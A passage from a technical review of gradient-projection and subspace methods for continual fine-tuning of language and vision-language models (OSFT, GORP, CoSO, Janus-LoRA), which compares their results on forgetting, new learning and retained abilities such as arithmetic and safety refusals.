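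Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on old inputs lying mainly along the strong directions. They checked this for one matrix in Granite 8B, another language model, using data from an earlier task. The inputs' components averaged 55.5, 18.1 and 1.8 along the three strongest directions, and less along each of the rest. This is encouraging for that matrix, but about 4,000 directions remain. If the components along those averaged 0.5, together they would make up over a fifth of the inputs' squared length.

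Gradients are another substitute, because they lie in the span of the layer inputs. But each input is weighted by its error, so examples the model already handles well contribute almost nothing. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Continual Gradient Low-Rank Projection Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that a small sample of layer inputs may misrepresent a large dataset. Their method, GORP, finds the protected directions from Adam's running average of the gradient at the end of each task. But with the usual decay rate of 0.9, the last 22 batches account for 90% of this average, so it may represent the whole task no better than a small sample does.

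Cheng and colleagues' method, CoSO, instead summarises the gradients throughout a task. When they used only the final gradient subspace, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

O-LoRA, a common baseline in this literature, uses earlier LoRA updates. LoRA adds a product BA to a frozen weight matrix, and the rows of A are directions in the layer's input space. O-LoRA trains a new pair of matrices for each task and penalises overlap with the earlier ones. This needs no extra data, but a LoRA matrix of rank 8 can record at most eight directions, even if the task's inputs occupy more. Like the gradients of later tasks, these matrices contain no direct record of what the model used in pretraining.

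### Full fine-tuning outside the strong directions

Orthogonal Subspace Fine-Tuning (OSFT), from Nayak and colleagues, computes the singular value decomposition of every weight matrix before each task. It freezes the directions with the largest singular values and trains the rest, keeping the trained directions orthogonal to the frozen ones. Because it repeats the decomposition for each task, it can also protect what recent tasks added, if those changes are now among the directions with the largest singular values.

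OSFT freezes a larger share of the directions in layers that change their inputs less. In each layer, this share is

0.1 + 0.7 × I

where I is the average cosine similarity between the layer's inputs and outputs, scaled to average 1 across all layers. A typical layer therefore keeps 80% of its directions frozen. Estimating I takes a small sample of the previous task's data.

A simpler schedule needs no old data and freezes a share (i − 1)/n of the directions for the i-th of n tasks. Over eight tasks, this leaves an average of 56% of the directions trainable. Nayak and colleagues give the same figure for their main test on LLaMA-2. If they used this schedule there, they trained on the first task without protecting anything the model had learned in pretraining.

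Their printed projection formula is weaker than the method they describe because it subtracts only the part of the gradient that connects strong input directions to strong output directions. For example, if the first input and first output directions of a two-by-two matrix are the strong ones, the formula blocks changes to the top-left entry but allows changes to the bottom-left one, which would alter the second output for a protected input. Their implementation avoids this by training only combinations of weak directions. But it applies the projection before the AdamW optimiser rescales the gradients, so some of the violations described in the previous section may remain.

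The main test used TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes code generation, mathematical reasoning and tasks in several languages. The table shows results for the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B. Just-learned accuracy is calculated from the other two measures.

| Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain full fine-tuning | 23.0 | −8.3 | 30.3 |
| Plain LoRA | 9.2 | −24.6 | 30.7 |
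| O-LoRA | 41.3 | −6.2 | 46.7 |
| OSFT | 48.4 | −7.1 | 54.6 |
| Separate model for each task | 57.6 | – | 57.6 |

OSFT learned new tasks almost eight points better than O-LoRA but forgot about one point more. Compared with separate models, it scored 3.0 points lower in learning the tasks and then lost another 6.2 points to forgetting. Nayak and colleagues describe forgetting under OSFT as near-negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 6.2-point loss. The two unprotected baselines are also suspiciously poor at learning new tasks, since separate fine-tuning reached 57.6%, so comparing OSFT with them gives little idea of how much new learning the constraint prevents.

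T5-Large, an older language model with 770 million weights, forgot a similar amount over 15 text classification and comprehension tasks. In the one task order with detailed results, OSFT's accuracy averaged 77.1% just after learning each task, close to the 78.1% for separate models, but fell to 71.6% by the end. Across three orders, its final accuracy averaged 71.3%, compared with 69.6% for O-LoRA.

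Results on a single task also suggest that a model can still learn well under the constraint. After training on a large set of mathematics problems, LLaMA-2 7B solved 69.7% of the school-level problems in GSM8K with OSFT and 66.5% with ordinary full fine-tuning. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 18.2% with OSFT and 19.8% with full fine-tuning.

The share of frozen directions strongly affects final accuracy, and freezing too many can hurt as much as freezing too few. On a short sequence of text classification tasks, LLaMA-2 7B reached 79.6% final accuracy with the default settings. Halving both the minimum and target shares lowered this to 51.5%, and raising them to 70% and 100% lowered it to 48.0%. Removing the projection, which let the trained directions drift into the frozen ones, lowered it to 31.2%.

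OSFT preserved some of the chat model's original abilities after training on TRACE, but not others. Accuracy on the MMLU exam rose slightly, from 46.6% to 47.7%, and accuracy on questions in several languages rose from 23.5% to 35.8%. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 26.1% to 7.7%, so the strong weight directions evidently did not contain everything the model needed for arithmetic. Nayak and colleagues note that other methods lose this ability too, and suggest training on worked reasoning to preserve it.

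### Protecting directions found from gradients

GORP trains LoRA matrices and full weight matrices together. It compresses the gradients of the full matrices to save memory, then projects both kinds of gradient against directions from earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same text benchmarks with T5-Large. N-LoRA in the table is a variant that reduces collisions between tasks by making their updates sparse.

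| Sequence | Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks | O-LoRA | 75.8 | −7.8 | 81.7 |
| 4 tasks | N-LoRA | 78.8 | −4.9 | 82.5 |
| 4 tasks | GORP | 79.8 | −0.8 | 80.4 |
| 15 tasks | O-LoRA | 69.6 | −16.4 | 84.9 |
| 15 tasks | N-LoRA | 72.4 | −6.5 | 78.5 |
| 15 tasks | GORP | 76.0 | −4.3 | 80.0 |

GORP had the highest final accuracy on both sequences, close to the 80.0% and 76.5% of joint training. Wang and colleagues say the additional trainable weights increase plasticity, but on the four-task sequence GORP learned new tasks slightly less well than either rival and led because it forgot less. On the 15-task sequence, O-LoRA's accuracy on tasks it had just learned is nearly seven points above the 78.1% of separate models, so its ACC and BWT may come from different runs.

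With LLaMA-2 7B on the short sequence, GORP reached 78.6% accuracy, N-LoRA 77.6% and O-LoRA 76.1%. An ablation with T5-Large shows that projection accounts for only part of the gain. GORP's accuracy fell by about 2.0 points without projection of the LoRA matrices and by 3.3 points without the full weight matrices.

CoSO has a cleaner ablation, though on images. Cheng and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 5, 10 or 20 tasks from ImageNet-R, with one classifier shared across all tasks. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

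| Method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSO without orthogonal projection | 79.4 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| CoSO | 82.4 | 80.7 | 78.3 |

Projection improved final accuracy by 3.0, 4.8 and 8.5 points, with larger gains on longer sequences. In the main comparison, CoSO's nearest competitor was VPT-NSP², which finished 2.4 to 3.2 points behind. VPT-NSP² also uses projection, but it trains additional input vectors, called prompts, instead of the network's weights. Cheng and colleagues measured final accuracy and average accuracy over the sequence, neither of which isolates how well the network learned each new task.

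CoSO's theoretical guarantee doesn't follow from its printed update rule. CoSO writes a layer's output as Y = WX and claims that the update leaves old outputs unchanged. But the rule, G − MMᵀG, removes old error directions from the gradient rather than old input directions. Suppose the old input is (1, 0) and its error was (1, 0), so M contains that error direction. If the same input now has the error (0, 1), the rule removes nothing, and the step changes the layer's second output on an old input. CoSO's accuracy gains are real, but they may come from separating the tasks' error directions, unless the code uses the opposite matrix layout.

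### Why projecting LoRA's gradients is not enough

LoRA makes orthogonality harder to maintain because two matrices change at once. If a step changes A by ΔA and B by ΔB, the output on an old input x changes by

BΔAx + ΔBAx + ΔBΔAx

Projecting A's gradient against the old inputs makes ΔAx zero, which removes the first and third terms. The second term remains unless Ax is also zero. For example, let A = (1, 1), B = 0.5 and x = (1, 0), so LoRA contributes 0.5 to the output. If training raises B to 0.7, that contribution rises to 0.7 even though A's update was orthogonal to x. SplitLoRA avoids this by fixing one matrix inside the free subspace and training only the other.

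Janus-LoRA, the method of Chen and colleagues, trains both matrices and corrects their updates. It first computes the change D that it would make to the full weight matrix after projection. It then finds the ΔA that comes closest to producing D through the current B, and uses ΔB to approximate the remainder. Leaving out a scaling factor and a small constant for numerical stability, the updates are

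ΔA = (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀD

ΔB = RAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹, where R = D − BΔA

The update to A preserves the old outputs exactly, because Dx = 0 implies ΔAx = 0. The update to B generally changes them by R applied to the projection of x onto the rows of A. This change can be nonzero even when Rx = 0. Adam then rescales both updates. The correction therefore reduces interference but does not guarantee orthogonality.

Chen and colleagues also added the correction to an ordinary combination of LoRA and GPM. The table shows results for a vision transformer on ten ImageNet-R tasks, with just-learned accuracy calculated as before. The "online basis" is Janus-LoRA's own estimate of the old-input subspace.

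| Method | ACC (%) | BWT (points) | Just-learned accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 64.2 | −21.9 | 83.9 |
| LoRA with GPM | 71.6 | −11.0 | 81.4 |
| LoRA with GPM, corrected | 73.8 | −4.0 | 77.4 |
| Online basis | 71.8 | −10.1 | 80.9 |
| Online basis, corrected | 74.4 | −4.4 | 78.4 |

The correction reduced forgetting by about six or seven points but lowered new learning by 2.5 to 4 points. LoRA with ordinary GPM had apparently learned new tasks well partly because its updates still changed old outputs. The complete Janus-LoRA recovers most of the lost new learning with the separation loss described earlier, which counters feature crowding.

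GPM keeps its stored directions fixed, but Janus-LoRA continually adjusts its 50 directions to fit the current batch of layer inputs. Its basis can therefore drift away from old tasks and cover directions that the new task needs. Increasing the basis from 25 to 100 directions improved BWT from −7.4 to −4.1 but slightly reduced final accuracy.

The form of pretraining also matters. Under LoRA with GPM, BWT was −11.0 for a network pretrained to classify images, −16.6 for one pretrained without labels, and −26.9 for one pretrained to outline objects.

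### Models that combine images and text

Experiments with vision-language models give the clearest evidence that protecting what a model learned from later tasks does not protect what it learned in pretraining. CLIP, one such model, places images and captions in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption. It can therefore recognise classes it was not specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification.

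*Stabilizing the Modality Gap* trains CLIP on 11 image collections in sequence. It applies projection to 12 blocks of layers in the image network and freezes everything else. The directions left open to updates may contain up to 15% of the old inputs' energy, so the method protects much less than GPM usually does.

The paper also tests distillation, which uses 1,000 general photographs to train the model to keep matching images to captions as the original CLIP did. In the table, zero-shot accuracy means accuracy on collections the model has not yet trained on.

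| Method | Final accuracy on learned tasks (%) | Zero-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| Distillation only | 80.7 | 64.0 |
| Projection only | 86.5 | 61.3 |
| Projection and distillation | 87.6 | 65.2 |

Separate fine-tuning for each collection reached 89.2%, so accuracy on the learned tasks with projection alone was close to the best available result. But projection alone lowered zero-shot accuracy by about four points, and using the 1,000 photographs restored almost all of that loss. According to the paper, the loss occurred because layer inputs from later tasks can't represent everything the model learned in pretraining.

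The choice of free directions also affected final accuracy, which fell from 87.6% to 83.6% when the method instead used Adam-NSCL's rule, with the cut-off at 50 times the smallest eigenvalue. The method uses a modest 462 mebibytes of memory for the 12 blocks.

In *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, Hu and Zhou (2026) measured the trade-off directly in a larger model. They trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which answers questions about images, on the eight tasks of the CoIN benchmark. They kept the language model and the image encoder frozen. Each task had its own module for generating prompts, and all tasks shared a small network that converts image features into inputs for the language model. Projection protected only this shared network, with an energy threshold of 0.99.

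| Method | Just-learned accuracy (%) | Final average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without projection | 69.01 | 64.86 |
| With projection | 68.05 | 67.48 |

Projection lowered new learning by 1.0 point and raised final accuracy by 2.6 points. Forgetting, measured by backward transfer (BWT), fell from 4.7 points to 0.7. This is a favourable trade, but the separate prompt modules already protected much of what the model learned for each task. The experiment doesn't show what projection would do if all the tasks shared the language model's weights.

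The benefit also varied between tasks. ImageNet classification improved by 10.5 points, which accounts for half of the average gain, while three of the eight tasks finished slightly worse. At test time, the model needed neither a task label nor old images, because it chose a prompt module by comparing each question and image with a stored summary of every task.

### Protecting deletions and safety training

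Projection can also protect outputs that aren't correct answers. In the unlearning method of Belieni and colleagues, described earlier, it keeps a later deletion request from disturbing the effects of earlier ones. This avoids part of the proxy problem, because each request comes with the text to delete. The method can record that text's layer inputs when it handles the request, instead of guessing which inputs mattered in pretraining.

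Even with those inputs protected, a paraphrased request for the deleted information can produce layer inputs outside the stored subspace, and later training could then change the model's answer. The model's general abilities are as hard to cover as in ordinary continual learning. Storing directions taken from deleted text could also raise privacy questions, because the directions retain some information about the text.

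Refusing harmful requests is another behaviour worth preserving, because companies often fine-tune chat models that developers have already trained to refuse them. Nayak and colleagues compared the safety of LLaMA-2's responses before and after training on TRACE. With OSFT, the responses were safer than the original model's in 18% of cases, equally safe in 78% and less safe in 4%. But with plain full fine-tuning, they were less safe in only 2% of cases and equally safe in the rest, so there was little damage for projection to prevent in this test.

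In a second, harder test with the language model Mistral-7B, later fine-tuning with OSFT lowered a safety score from 93.1 to 71.8. A method that restricts training to a sparse set of weights lowered it to 63.4. The strong weight directions may miss safety behaviour for the same reason they missed arithmetic, since a behaviour can be important without using the directions that a layer amplifies most.

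### Replay and on-policy learning

Direct comparisons at this scale generally favour projection over replay. With T5-Large, replay reached 57.8% accuracy on the short text sequence, compared with 75.9% for OSFT and 79.8% for GORP. On the 15 tasks, Nayak and colleagues report 54.2% for replay, while Wang and colleagues report 45.4%. This difference of nearly nine points suggests that the replay baseline depends heavily on its settings.

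Nayak and colleagues also compared the methods on TRACE under the same training schedule, varying the main settings of each. OSFT combined new learning and retention better than replay with 5, 10 or 15% of the old tasks' data. It also preserved general helpfulness better, with responses that were less helpful than the original chat model's in 20% of cases, compared with 72% for replay.

In Hu and colleagues' language-model experiment, replay with even a tiny buffer led to slightly less forgetting than standard projection. The better choice probably depends on whether suitable old data exist and how well they cover the abilities worth keeping.

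On-policy reinforcement learning limits change in a different way, by having the model generate its own answers and reinforcing those that earn a high reward. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers may require much larger changes, because the set can include answers the model would rarely have given.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, which the model gives with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps A and B in proportion, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.92. Fine-tuning on examples that all answer B would eventually raise B's probability to 1, with a divergence of 2.30. Both models answer correctly every time, but the first has changed less. In practice, reinforcement learning might settle on A alone, which gives a divergence of 1.20.

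Projection limits how much weight changes affect the model's outputs on old inputs. On-policy learning favours new answers close to those the model already gives, but a small change in its answers to new questions doesn't guarantee a small change on old ones. In principle, training could use both. None of the six projection methods tested here was compared with an on-policy baseline, so the results don't show which approach would preserve more of the model's earlier abilities at the same level of new learning.
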